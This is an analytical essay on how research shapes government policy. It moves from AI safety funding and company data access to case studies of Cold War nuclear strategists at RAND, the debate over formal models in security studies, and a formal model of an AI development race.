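Someone has to pay researchers during those three years. In AI safety, much of the money has come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Since January 2024 it has given more than $205 million to groups and individuals working on advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

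In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. An office with few technical staff could get an expert for free. Critics said the money would draw Congress's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. They also feared it would encourage licensing rules that suited leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funder. Horizon said it did not tell its fellows which policies to support.

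That December, Politico reported that the research organisation RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND staff had also helped draft President Biden's October executive order on AI. RAND said its staff had provided technical expertise at the White House's request, and it defended the independence of its research.

RAND confirmed that its experts took part, and most claims of influence lack such confirmation. Its answer doesn't show which provisions would have been different without them. The White House had its own interest in the subject, and Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had worked there until 2022, so officials might have called him regardless of who funded RAND. The grants probably mattered most because they ensured that RAND had people working on AI when the White House called. That is a form of power, because researchers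 without a donor could not have offered the same help at short notice.

The critics' argument about companies is harder to assess. A funder can have ties to AI companies and also sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and both would lead it to support some of the same rules. A better test would be whether the people it funds are free to support a proposal that reduces the danger but costs those companies a great deal. If they are, the critics' argument is much weaker.

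Donors can also influence research without asking for a particular conclusion. The publication Transformer describes a surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's inner parts produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisers and funders need people to fund. A student who enters this field because it has funding may do excellent work, but will have less time for other questions that a regulator might need answered.

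### The companies' lead in citations

AI companies also do a large share of the research themselves. Strauss and colleagues compared research from January 2020 to March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used their set of 9,439 papers on generative AI, which included 1,178 on safety and reliability, and divided credit for each paper according to how many of its authors worked at each institution.

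Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. For generative AI as a whole, the universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies, but the companies' papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. The companies' lead is probably larger, because the data appear to omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations.

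These figures show whose work other researchers use. A paper that introduces a popular training method may be unknown to officials and still collect far more citations than a report that changes a law. Measuring influence on policy would require tracing the companies' findings into official documents and decisions, which Strauss and colleagues did not attempt.

Their findings on neglected subjects are more directly relevant to policy. They searched titles and abstracts for words about risks that arise once people use AI products, such as misinformation or mistakes in medical settings. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched.

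| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, even though families had already sued one company over teenagers who formed romantic attachments to its bots. A keyword search misses papers that use other terms, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

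Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a belief in the AI safety community that the gravest risks come from the model itself. Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, because universities have no product to protect but neglected these subjects almost as much. Academics may have followed the companies' choice of topics or lacked the data to study anything else.

### How dependence on companies steers academic questions

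Suppose a university researcher wants to know how often a chatbot encourages users who are losing touch with reality. She writes 1,000 test conversations, and the chatbot responds badly in 2% of them. A regulator would ask how many people this affects. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, it responds badly about 200 times a day if one conversation in 10,000 resembles her tests, and about 20,000 times if one in 100 does. Only the company has the records needed to tell which figure is closer, so she may publish the 2% and move on to another test.

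Companies hold records of what users ask, reports of safety incidents, and the results of internal tests. They sometimes share data with academics, but Strauss and colleagues write that such partnerships typically restrict access and require the company's approval before publication. A researcher who will need access again has a reason to avoid questions that would embarrass the company, even if nobody has told her to.

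Some academics respond by joining a company. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers think they have to work in industry to study the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, described policy, legal and communications staff searching papers for unflattering implications. He said people avoided projects they did not expect the company to let them publish. His account covers only one company, but outsiders would not know that these projects had been avoided.

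Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of independent access to company data. Companies would supply privacy-protected records of how people use high-risk AI products, including details of the model version involved. Approved academics could study limited samples, auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The law would protect companies from some liability for what they disclosed, much as American law protects banks that report suspicious transactions.

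With that access, the researcher in the example could estimate the number of affected users and check whether a new version of the chatbot had reduced that number. She could also publish a result that the company disliked without losing her data. She would still need funding, and officials could still ignore her.

Companies have little reason to open their records voluntarily, since the records could help someone sue them. Governments would probably have to require them to, but officials who doubt there is a problem may want to see the evidence first.

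## Did the nuclear strategists change what governments did?

The civilian strategists who studied nuclear weapons after 1945 had the access that many AI researchers want. The US Air Force, which would have dropped most of the bombs, paid for much of their research, showed them its secret plans and attended their briefings. If research on a dangerous technology can change what a government does, the effect should be visible in this case.

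Supporters of all four views can cite this record as evidence, because the strategists often answered questions that officials had asked, brought calculation to a subject with few facts, formed a small network whose members moved into government, and were funded largely by the military. To tell which of these mattered, we can apply the four tests of influence to each case, starting with whether the research came before the decision and ending with whether officials would have decided differently without it.

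### RAND and its main client

The Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1945 to keep civilian scientists working on military problems after the war. It began inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit in 1948, though the Air Force still provided most of its money. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) credits RAND and researchers close to it with creating much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy over about 15 years. One such term was "second-strike capability", the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

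RAND's analysts had a good deal of freedom and sometimes told the Air Force things it did not want to hear. But the Air Force was competing with the Navy for money and missions, so it had a reason to promote findings that favoured its weapons. Its use of a RAND study therefore doesn't by itself show that the study changed anyone's mind.

### Brodie and the early war plans

Bernard Brodie was at Yale when he edited *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), one of the first books on what the atomic bomb meant for strategy. He reasoned that one bomb could ruin a city and that no defence was likely to stop every bomber. Having more bombs than the enemy would therefore give little protection, because the enemy needed only enough to destroy the main cities. A country's best protection was the enemy's fear of retaliation, so its first task was to make sure it could still retaliate after an attack. Until then,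 Brodie wrote, the military had existed mainly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

American war planners kept treating the bomb as a more powerful version of the weapons they had used against Germany and Japan. A late 1948 plan called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. In 1950 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, brought Brodie in to review the target lists. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that Brodie found no worked-out account of how the bombing would make the Soviet Union stop fighting. The job soon ended, and Brodie moved to RAND.

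The plan in force in 1961 was larger still. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, it involved massive attacks on the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China, even if China stayed out of the war.

Brodie's book came early, but the war plans did not follow its argument that the military's main purpose should now be to avert war. A brutal war plan is still compatible with that purpose, because it covers what happens if deterrence fails. Presidents may also have absorbed Brodie's idea without changing the plans, which would count as conceptual use. But a president who had seen photographs of Hiroshima could have reached the same conclusion without reading Brodie, so even this kind of influence is hard to establish.

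### Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases

Albert Wohlstetter's study of where to base bombers has a better claim to have changed a decision. It began in the summer of 1951 with questions from the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters. According to a later RAND summary, the team sped up the work in 1952 at Vandenberg's request, finished the first phase in 1953, and briefed it throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. Histories of RAND usually put the number of briefings at more than 90.

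The Air Force's main bomber, the B-47, could reach targets 1,750 nautical miles away and return. Soviet targets lay between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of its roughly 1,600 B-47s at home in peacetime and move them to a network of about 70 overseas bases once war began. In the full report, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared four alternatives:

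- Bombers could operate from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union.
- They could operate from overseas bases further back.
- They could fly from the United States and refuel in the air from tanker aircraft.
- They could fly from the United States and land briefly at overseas bases to refuel.

The team judged each basing option by the distance from the base to the targets, to the best places to enter Soviet airspace, to American supplies, and to the bases from which the Soviets could attack. Refuelling in the air kept the bombers away from Soviet attack, but a B-47 force with tankers cost three times as much at 3,600 nautical miles as at its normal range, and ten times as much at 5,200. Destroying 80% of the chosen industrial targets would cost more than three times as much with refuelling in the air as with refuelling on the ground.

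To calculate how many bombers each system would lose on the ground, the team estimated the size of a Soviet attack, the share of attackers that would get through, what would be on each base when they arrived, and the damage the bombs would do. With too little warning, a single mass attack committing 120 bombs to the American bases could destroy 75–85% of the medium bombers. With enough warning to fly the aircraft away, losses would fall below 20%. Some remedies were cheap, such as using radar data to trigger an evacuation automatically and building new taxiways so that crews could tow broken aircraft off the base.

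Bombers based overseas would probably have no time to escape an attack. Five-sixths of the planned bases were within 100 miles of the sea, close enough for submarines to attack. The team therefore recommended basing the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases only for refuelling, so that few bombers would usually be there during an attack. It admitted that it had no reliable knowledge of what the Soviets would be able to do by 1956.

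The report's influence is hard to measure because, as Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledge, the Air Force had already adopted refuelling bases for some medium bombers and was moving closer to their preferred system. They attribute the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile. But the report is dated April 1954, after the briefings, so the briefings may also have contributed. The Air Force later relied heavily on long-range B-52s and jet tankers, an approach closer to the option the study had rejected as too expensive.

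This still looks like instrumental use, though only of part of the advice. The client had asked the question, the answer included cost estimates, and the commanders could change the bases without persuading Congress to adopt a new strategy. The case fits the relevance view well, and it also fits Carol Weiss's expectation that single studies mostly affect narrow decisions.

Wohlstetter brought the argument to a wider public in a 1959 article, "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which warned that having nuclear weapons did not guarantee the ability to retaliate. When a General Smith thought he was dismissing overseas bases, Wohlstetter replied in a letter, available on the *Air & Space Forces Magazine* website, that he considered them "indispensable". RAND continued to study how to attack and defend air bases, and Vick and Ashby trace this research from 1951 to 2020 in *Winning the Battle of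 the Airfields*.

### Schelling's argument about surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel Prize, turned the problem of exposed bombers into a general argument about why two governments might fight a war that neither wanted.

Suppose each side has 100 bombers, each bomber that gets off the ground destroys one city, and each government cares only about how many of its own cities it loses. If the bombers are exposed, a surprise attack destroys 85 of the victim's bombers, and the attacker loses 15 cities to the rest. A government that waits loses 100 cities if the other side attacks, so its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the probability of an attack. Attacking first looks better once that probability passes 15%.

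During a crisis, a false alarm leads one government to put the probability of being attacked at 20%. It now expects to lose 20 cities by waiting and 15 by attacking, so it has a reason to attack. The other government can do the same calculation and see that its rival has a reason to attack, which gives it a much stronger reason to attack first. Each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid, even if neither is aggressive.

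Now suppose that warning and evacuation would save 80 of the 100 bombers. An attacker would lose 80 cities, so attacking looks better only if the probability of being hit first is above 80%. The same false alarm would not change the decision. Each side is therefore safer if the other side's bombers are safe too, and the arms controllers' case against missile defences rests on the same reasoning.

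Francis Gavin, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, notes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) that historians disagree about whether Schelling, Brodie or Wohlstetter had this idea first, and that Schelling said Wohlstetter had influenced him deeply. Gavin also thinks that Schelling and his colleagues relied on bad history. They treated Pearl Harbor as if it had come without warning, although it followed months of growing American economic pressure on Japan, and they saw the First World War as close to an accident. If governments usually go to war for political reasons, making surprise attack less attractive reduces the danger of war less than Schelling thought.

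Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers for most of the 1950s, drew a different lesson from their vulnerability. Kaplan reports that in 1957 LeMay told a member of a presidential panel that if he saw the Soviets preparing to attack, he would destroy their aircraft before they took off. He planned to solve the problem by striking first, which Schelling considered the danger.

### The Berlin paper of July 1961

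In the summer of 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened the position of the United States and its allies in West Berlin, a city deep inside East Germany. Soviet and East German forces nearby could easily defeat any relief column. President Kennedy had to consider what to do if they destroyed an American division on its way to the city.

In "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis", dated 5 July, Schelling argued that a threat of all-out nuclear war would not be believable, and that using nuclear weapons to win a local battle would probably lead either to a pause or to general war. A few nuclear explosions might instead convince Soviet leaders that the risk of going on was too high. Destroying the target would be "incidental to the message", so he thought planners should choose weapons and targets based on what Soviet leaders would infer about American resolve.

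Kennedy received the paper at his holiday home over the weekend of 21 July, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, noted that it had made a "deep impression" on him. Few academics have such good evidence that a president read their work during a crisis. But Bundy's note doesn't show that Kennedy agreed with the paper, which could have made a deep impression by alarming him. In the Texas National Security Review podcast episode *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, Gavin imagines Kennedy thinking the advice was "really nuts", though that is a guess too.

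Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official who advised Kennedy in the crisis, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, later explained why he thought the plan was flawed. If the Americans used three weapons, he said, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would answer with 12. At some point one side would stop sending messages and take the advantage of a full first strike. Gavin quotes this from a 1983 interview, so it is better evidence of a flaw in the plan than of what officials told Kennedy in 1961.

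Some of Schelling's thinking was already in circulation. *Report by Dean Acheson*, prepared for the government a week earlier, had called the crisis a "conflict of wills". Schelling added a way to use nuclear weapons in such a conflict. In his televised speech on 25 July, Kennedy announced larger conventional forces and did not mention demonstration shots. In September he asked the military about a limited first strike, which is quite different from a demonstration shot. The National Security Archive attributes that question partly to a report by Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff.

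Official policy in October nevertheless contained a step much like Schelling's. National Security Action Memorandum 109 set out a sequence of responses in Berlin. If conventional fighting failed, the first nuclear option was selective attacks meant mainly to demonstrate the will to use nuclear weapons. Schelling's paper may well have helped to put that option on the list, since it came first, a high official noted its effect and the two texts are similar. But others could have thought of demonstration shots too. The Americans never had to carry out the plan, and the evidence that the paper affected how Kennedy handled the crisis is weak.

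### The disputed link to the bombing of North Vietnam

Schelling described military force as a form of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and in *Arms and Influence* (1966) he used the term "compellence" for the use of force to make an opponent change its behaviour. From March 1965 the United States bombed North Vietnam with gradually increasing intensity, hoping to persuade its leaders to stop supporting the insurgency in the South.

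Gavin traces this campaign to Schelling through John McNaughton, Schelling's friend and protégé, who helped plan the bombing as an assistant secretary of defense. This is plausible because Schelling's ideas were in print, McNaughton knew them well, and the campaign was meant more to send signals than to defeat an army.

The link is less simple in Kaplan's account. In 1964 McNaughton asked Schelling what the United States should demand that North Vietnam stop doing. It had to be something that the North could stop, that the Americans could see had stopped, and that the North could not simply start again later. They talked for over an hour and found no good answer. But Schelling said that a bombing campaign should last no more than a few weeks, because it would either work by then or not work at all. The campaign lasted until late 1968. If the government was using his theory, it ignored his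 time limit.

Officials had other reasons to escalate gradually. President Johnson feared that a sudden, heavy attack would bring China into the war. *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002), a paper on the website of the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, quotes the journalist Henry Brandon's view that "graduated response" was a lesson of the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had increased the pressure in steps in 1962 and the Soviets had withdrawn their missiles, so officials who had been through that crisis did not need a Harvard economist's advice to use the method again.

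Schelling's work probably gave McNaughton terms for describing the bombing campaign and made it seem more reasonable. Johnson would probably still have bombed North Vietnam in much the same way if Schelling had never written. McNaughton's use of the theory was conceptual if he became confident in it before he decided on bombing, and legitimating if he became confident in it afterwards. He died in a plane crash in 1967, before he could give a full account.

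### RAND analysts in McNamara's Pentagon

Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, hired several people from RAND. Charles Hitch, head of its economics department, took charge of the Pentagon's budget. Alain Enthoven led a new staff that compared the cost and effect of weapons. Henry Rowen, one of Wohlstetter's co-authors on the basing study, joined the office that dealt with international security.

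Hitch changed how the Pentagon planned its spending. Each service had drawn up its own budget, largely a year at a time. Under the new system, the Air Force's missiles and the Navy's submarine missiles appeared together in one programme for strategic forces, with costs for several years ahead. The Secretary could then ask which would do the same job for less money. RAND economists had developed this kind of budgeting in the 1950s, and Hitch had made the economic case for it in a 1960 book with Roland McKean.

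The new budget system is the clearest success in the record. McNamara had run Ford and would probably have tightened control of the budget anyway, but the form of the system came from RAND. The proposal was good, but it also needed RAND people in posts where they could carry it out and a powerful Secretary who overruled services that disliked it.

RAND's influence on plans for nuclear war was more mixed. William Kaufmann argued that the United States should initially attack military targets and spare Soviet cities, to give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American ones. McNamara adopted the idea and announced it in June 1962. The Air Force also liked it, because a long list of military targets justified more missiles and bombers. McNamara then moved away from the doctrine, partly to resist Air Force demands for more weapons. He began to size the arsenal by whether it could still destroy a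 set share of the Soviet population and industry after a Soviet attack.

McNamara therefore used the research conceptually, while the Air Force used it largely for legitimation. McNamara's new test helped him limit the number of missiles, but the war plans still assigned many of them to military targets.

### Four judgements of the same record

Four authors have studied much of this history and reached different conclusions. Michael Desch, in his chapter *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End*, accepts that social science sometimes affected strategy directly, but thinks it more often gave presidents and senior officials a way to think about confrontations with other nuclear powers. He thinks the strategists then went wrong by prioritising logical rigour and sophisticated methods over concrete policy problems.

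Bruce Kuklick, a historian at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that the ideas of defence intellectuals mostly gave politicians respectable reasons for doing what they already wanted to do. Kaplan, by contrast, thinks the strategists had real power and often used it badly.

| Author | Judgement | Evidence that supports it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desch | Mostly indirect influence, then a dead end | Kennedy's interest in the Berlin paper | Hitch's budget system, a direct effect |
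| Kuklick | Mainly legitimating use | The Air Force's use of the "no cities" doctrine | Changes that the services resisted |
| Kaplan | Real influence, often with bad results | RAND staff in senior Pentagon posts | War plans that changed little |
| Gavin | Stability theory and actual policy diverged | American plans to use nuclear weapons first | The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences |

Ellsberg's experience supports Kaplan's point about bad results. In the late 1950s, RAND analysts worked intensely on the danger that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles and could destroy American bombers on the ground. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the number of such missiles at four, while the United States had about 40. Ellsberg later wrote that this figure invalidated almost all the secret studies he had worked on. The analysts had helped spread the alarm behind a costly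 missile programme, although the Air Force and the intelligence agencies had produced even more alarming forecasts.

Gavin has the best explanation of why good theory could have little effect on military plans. Texas National Security Review's interview describes the problem American leaders faced in Europe. Matching the Soviet army would have been ruinously expensive, leaving Europe seemed dangerous, and almost nobody wanted West Germany to have its own bomb. So they promised to defend West Germany with American nuclear weapons. To keep the fighting off German soil, they needed to be able to hit Soviet forces early, perhaps before those forces attacked. By Schelling's reasoning, this made a crisis more dangerous, but it kept the alliance together and discouraged allies from building their own nuclear weapons.

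The United States is not the only case. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey, 2023) reviews four books that explain why states pursue expansive nuclear policies even though, in theory, mutual deterrence should reduce the pressure to compete.

The four authors disagree partly because they look for influence in different places, and there is a great deal of it in appointments but little in target lists. The basing case and the budget system are good evidence against the claim that research only justified decisions already made, but the sceptics have the better case on plans for nuclear war.

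Archives could settle some of the remaining questions. Air Force records from 1951 to 1953 could show whether commanders began changing the base system before or after they heard Wohlstetter's findings. McNaughton's drafts from 1964 and early 1965 might show whether he used Schelling's reasoning to choose the bombing or only to defend it. The government still withholds many details of its war plans, which would show how far Kaufmann's ideas reached the people who assigned targets. Soviet records matter too, because a signal works only if the other side notices it. Gavin says the Soviets missed the message when the United States put its nuclear forces on alert during the 1973 Middle East war.

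### What AI researchers take from the nuclear case

Researchers often look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. They cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and safety rules within a country.

Hatz finds three uses for comparing AI to nuclear weapons, even if the two are not very similar. First, the comparison provides concepts such as deterrence. Some authors have adapted this concept to propose that states could deter each other from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the necessary infrastructure. Second, it provides warnings, such as the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The plan failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance,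 so a plan that locks in one country's lead in AI may fail too. Third, it makes ambitious ideas respectable, because governments once seriously discussed giving up control of a powerful technology.

Her selection of works probably makes the analogy look more useful than it is, because she included only studies that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations. This leaves out critics who reject the comparison without studying a nuclear case in detail. She also did not try to measure whether the 43 works influenced policy. The history of "stability" is a reason for caution about the first use, since officials can adopt a concept and still build the forces it warns against.

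Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, wants to copy the nuclear strategists' institution as well as their ideas. He argues that AI policy lacks shared concepts and that even "AI safety" has at least four meanings. He proposes an independent institute of about 14 resident scholars, with a budget of roughly $12 million a year and at least a decade to work. The scholars would build models of competition between AI developers, study whether safety frameworks restrain companies, and investigate failures. He says the institute should be revised or abandoned if it has not informed any decision after five years.

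Wallsten cites RAND's failures over Vietnam and its lack of democratic oversight, and he accepts that nobody knows whether its main concepts would have emerged without it. Yet he says that those concepts made nuclear governance possible, a stronger claim than this record can support.

His design also leaves out much of what seems to have given RAND its influence. To protect the institute's independence, he would give it an irrevocable endowment, keep it away from political capitals, and let scholars choose the research. RAND was based in California, but the Air Force paid for its staff to travel constantly to Washington. Wohlstetter's team had a client who asked the question and commanders who could act on the answer, and Hitch succeeded after he had moved into the Pentagon. An institute without these ties might produce more honest work that fewer officials use.

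Wallsten adds that the scholars would not need access to AI models, because Schelling and Wohlstetter did not need enriched uranium. The comparison is fair for Schelling, whose argument required only a few general facts about weapons. But Wohlstetter relied on the Air Force to tell him where the bombers were, how far the radar reached and how quickly crews could get away. A study of whether safety frameworks restrain AI companies would need similar details about the companies' internal decisions.

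The comparison has other limits. Nuclear strategists mostly studied two governments, while AI involves many states and companies. RAND's analysts also had one clear aim, to make a catastrophic war less likely, but AI researchers have not agreed on a comparable aim.

Private ownership of AI may be the most important difference for research. The Air Force could open its files to RAND and then move its own bombers. A government that wants to follow a researcher's advice on AI usually has to persuade companies to change what they do or pass a law requiring it.

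## Does formal method cost researchers their audience?

Schelling made his case about surprise attack with simple examples, and he warned against treating strategy as a branch of mathematics. From the mid-1980s, a new generation of security scholars used far more mathematics than he had. They built formal models that specify the players and what each one wants, knows and can do, then proved which outcomes follow if everyone chooses rationally. In 1999 the journal *International Security* published a quarrel over whether this work was useful to anyone else.

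### Walt's charge and the replies

Stephen Walt, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, attacked formal methods in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999). He granted that mathematics makes arguments more precise and exposes contradictions, but complained that scholars often used elaborate models to reach conclusions nobody doubted, such as that states don't start a crisis when they think the other side has a big advantage. Others, he said, gave new names to old ideas, and few tested their claims. By his count, only 35 of the 89 formal articles that four journals had published since 1989 offered empirical support.

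He also thought technical writing shuts out readers who might spot a mistake and officials who might use the findings. Twenty years before Desch's book, he blamed a "cult of irrelevance" in social science.

The journal printed five replies. In *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, Powell compared formal models to an accounting standard. Proper accounts let an outsider see how a firm arrived at its profit, and a model lets other scholars see how an author got from assumptions to a conclusion.

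Schelling argued that the fear of a surprise attack can itself cause a war. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow point out in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions* that Powell found an unstated assumption in this argument, that neither government can end the crisis by giving up what is in dispute. If either can, nuclear war happens only by accident. Schelling and a large literature after him had missed this. A president might still refuse to give up West Berlin, but he should know that the danger depends partly on his refusal.

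Models can also produce results that intuition misses. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow cite a model by Randall Calvert in which a leader does better with advisers who usually agree with her, although most people assume that she needs advisers with varied opinions. An objection from a loyal adviser makes her reconsider her plan, while she would attribute a regular critic's objection to bias.

The two sides disagreed even about what Walt's count meant. Walt had found empirical support in roughly 40% of formal articles, which Powell took as proof that formal scholars do care about testing. Powell added that two of the most influential non-formal works in the field contained no systematic tests either. Neither compared the 40% with a figure for non-formal articles. Powell admitted that he and Walt had both chosen examples to suit their case, and that no social scientist should take either assessment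 seriously on that evidence.

The most important concession for officials came from Niou and Ordeshook, who accepted in *Return of the Luddites* that formal work on security seldom starts from a well-documented fact that needs explaining. A scholar who starts from a model may well end up answering a question that no government has.

### A test on Fearon's model of war

Both sides discussed a 1995 article by James Fearon on why rational governments fight. In an invented example of its logic, two governments, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100 points to each. Each would lose 10 points by fighting, whatever the outcome, and A has a 60% chance of winning the whole territory. War is therefore worth 50 points to A and 30 to B on average. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 points leaves both better off than war, so it is puzzling that they would ever fight.

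One of Fearon's two main answers is private information. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 80%, while B thinks A's chance is 50%. A will now refuse anything less than 70 points, and B will not give it more than 60. They could compare what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can trust the other's claims.

The other answer is a commitment problem. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. War would then be worth nothing to B, and A could demand the whole territory. A may sincerely promise not to, but nobody can enforce the promise, so B may prefer to fight now.

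Walt thought the article insightful but not new. Scholars had long known that no world government makes states keep their treaties, and that states miscalculate when their rivals hide things. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow replied that the lack of a world government doesn't by itself explain why two states fail to find a bargain that would spare them a war. They also distinguished private information from ordinary secrets. A government can show its rival a hidden missile but can't easily prove how determined it is.

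Walt's critics argue more convincingly about originality, but his case about practical use is stronger. Fearon's article contained no empirical test, and Fearon acknowledged that both problems it describes are always present in world politics, so they can't explain why war breaks out in one year and not another. The model could not give an official in a crisis an estimate of how likely war is, but it could suggest two good questions: whether the rival has any believable way to show its resolve, and whether anyone could guarantee a deal.

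Those two questions can be stated in one sentence without algebra. The mathematics was useful for working out the argument, and would put off an official only if the author also used it to present the argument to them. Powell's point about transparency and Walt's point about obscurity are compatible because they apply to different readers.

### What officials said they found useful

None of this showed what officials wanted, so the political scientists Avey and Desch (2013) asked them. For *2011 Policymaker Survey*, they tried to contact 915 people who had held senior national security posts under Bill Clinton or either President Bush, and 234 (about a quarter) completed the survey. Respondents averaged 59 years of age and 24 years in government, and 26% had doctorates.

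PolMeth's *Which Methodologies Are Useful for Policy-Making?* reports that the officials rated formal modelling, quantitative analysis and operations research as less useful than case studies and research on particular regions. Avey and Desch's 2014 article, quoted in LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014), adds that the gap between scientific ambition and officials' needs was widest at the top of government and tended to be wider among better-educated officials. Their explanation is that people who know advanced techniques appreciate their limits as well as their promise. Age may also play a part, since someone who was 59 in 2011 had probably finished studying before the new wave of formal work began.

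Officials are not simply averse to mathematics, though. When Avey and Desch asked about whole disciplines, 64% of respondents called the arguments and evidence of economics very useful, compared with 33% for political science, and economics is probably the most mathematical of the social sciences. Governments also employ many economists, who can turn a model into a forecast or a cost estimate before a minister sees it.

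The survey included a question about Bueno de Mesquita's own "expected utility" approach, in which leaders weigh costs and benefits and act on the result. Only 21% of respondents had heard of it, compared with 99% for mutual assured destruction. Of those who knew the approach, 45% said it influenced their work, about the same as the 47% for the theory that democracies don't fight each other. But the 45% is based on only 44 people, who may have known the approach because they liked it.

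Meanwhile, the Central Intelligence Agency had been using Policon, a computer program based on the same research. Experts on a country supplied data about the people with a stake in a decision, and the program forecast the outcome. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow quote a CIA official, Stanley Feder, who reported that it was right about 90% of the time. The intelligence community's own forecasts usually came from the same analysts who had supplied the data, but whenever the two forecasts contradicted each other, the program was right.

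Bueno de Mesquita invented the model, so he is not a neutral source, and a 90% success rate is hard to judge without knowing how often a simpler method would have been right. Still, an intelligence agency used this formal model, even though four out of five senior officials in the later survey did not recognise the theory behind it. An official can rely on a forecast without knowing or caring what method produced it.

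Surveys that ask officials what they use don't separate the method from the writing. An official who rates formal models as useless may be thinking of journal articles, and may rely every week on a budget forecast that came from a model. Her answer also doesn't show what she would do with a model's conclusion if a colleague explained it in two minutes. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* adds that the respondents were mostly senior and from the Defense Department, while junior staff across government often find and use the scholarship.

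Later surveys widened the sample. TRIP (2018), a project at the College of William and Mary, surveyed officials who had worked on security, trade or development under Bill Clinton, George W. Bush or Barack Obama. In *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?*, Avey, Desch, Parajon and colleagues (2022) found that officials in these fields frequently engage with academic ideas. They also ran experiments within the survey to estimate how academic agreement affects officials' views and which kinds of research output are most useful. These experiments are better than asking officials to explain their own behaviour, but they still measure answers on a questionnaire.

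These officials are also getting harder to reach. TRIP's *Policymaker Report 2022* describes another survey sent to 3,579 officials, of whom 291 (about 8%) replied. If officials who like research are more likely to answer a survey about it, the results will overstate how interested officials are in research.

### A race between two AI developers

The best-known formal model in AI safety is in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published through Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety, which slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that all goes well and a 30% chance of a disaster for everyone.

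In a simple model of a race between two teams, each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, and each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the race is blind, neither team knows either team's skill. Both then choose a safety level of 0.5, and each has a 25% chance of winning without a disaster. If one team cuts its safety to 0.4, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 60%, but its chance of winning without a disaster falls to 23.8%. Raising its safety to 0.6 instead would lower that chance to 24.3%. Neither team gains by changing its choice, so both stay at 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

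If both teams know both skill levels, say 0.6 and 0.5, the weaker team has nothing to lose, so it will give up all its safety if that might win the race. The stronger team can maintain a safety level of just under 0.1 and still finish first, so the risk of disaster is about 90%. The average gap between two random skill levels from 0 to 1 is one-third, so the average risk in an open race is 67%.

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. It does help when one team is far ahead, because a leader who knows she has a big lead can take more safety precautions than she would if she didn't know. But the lead is larger than 0.5 in only a quarter of races.

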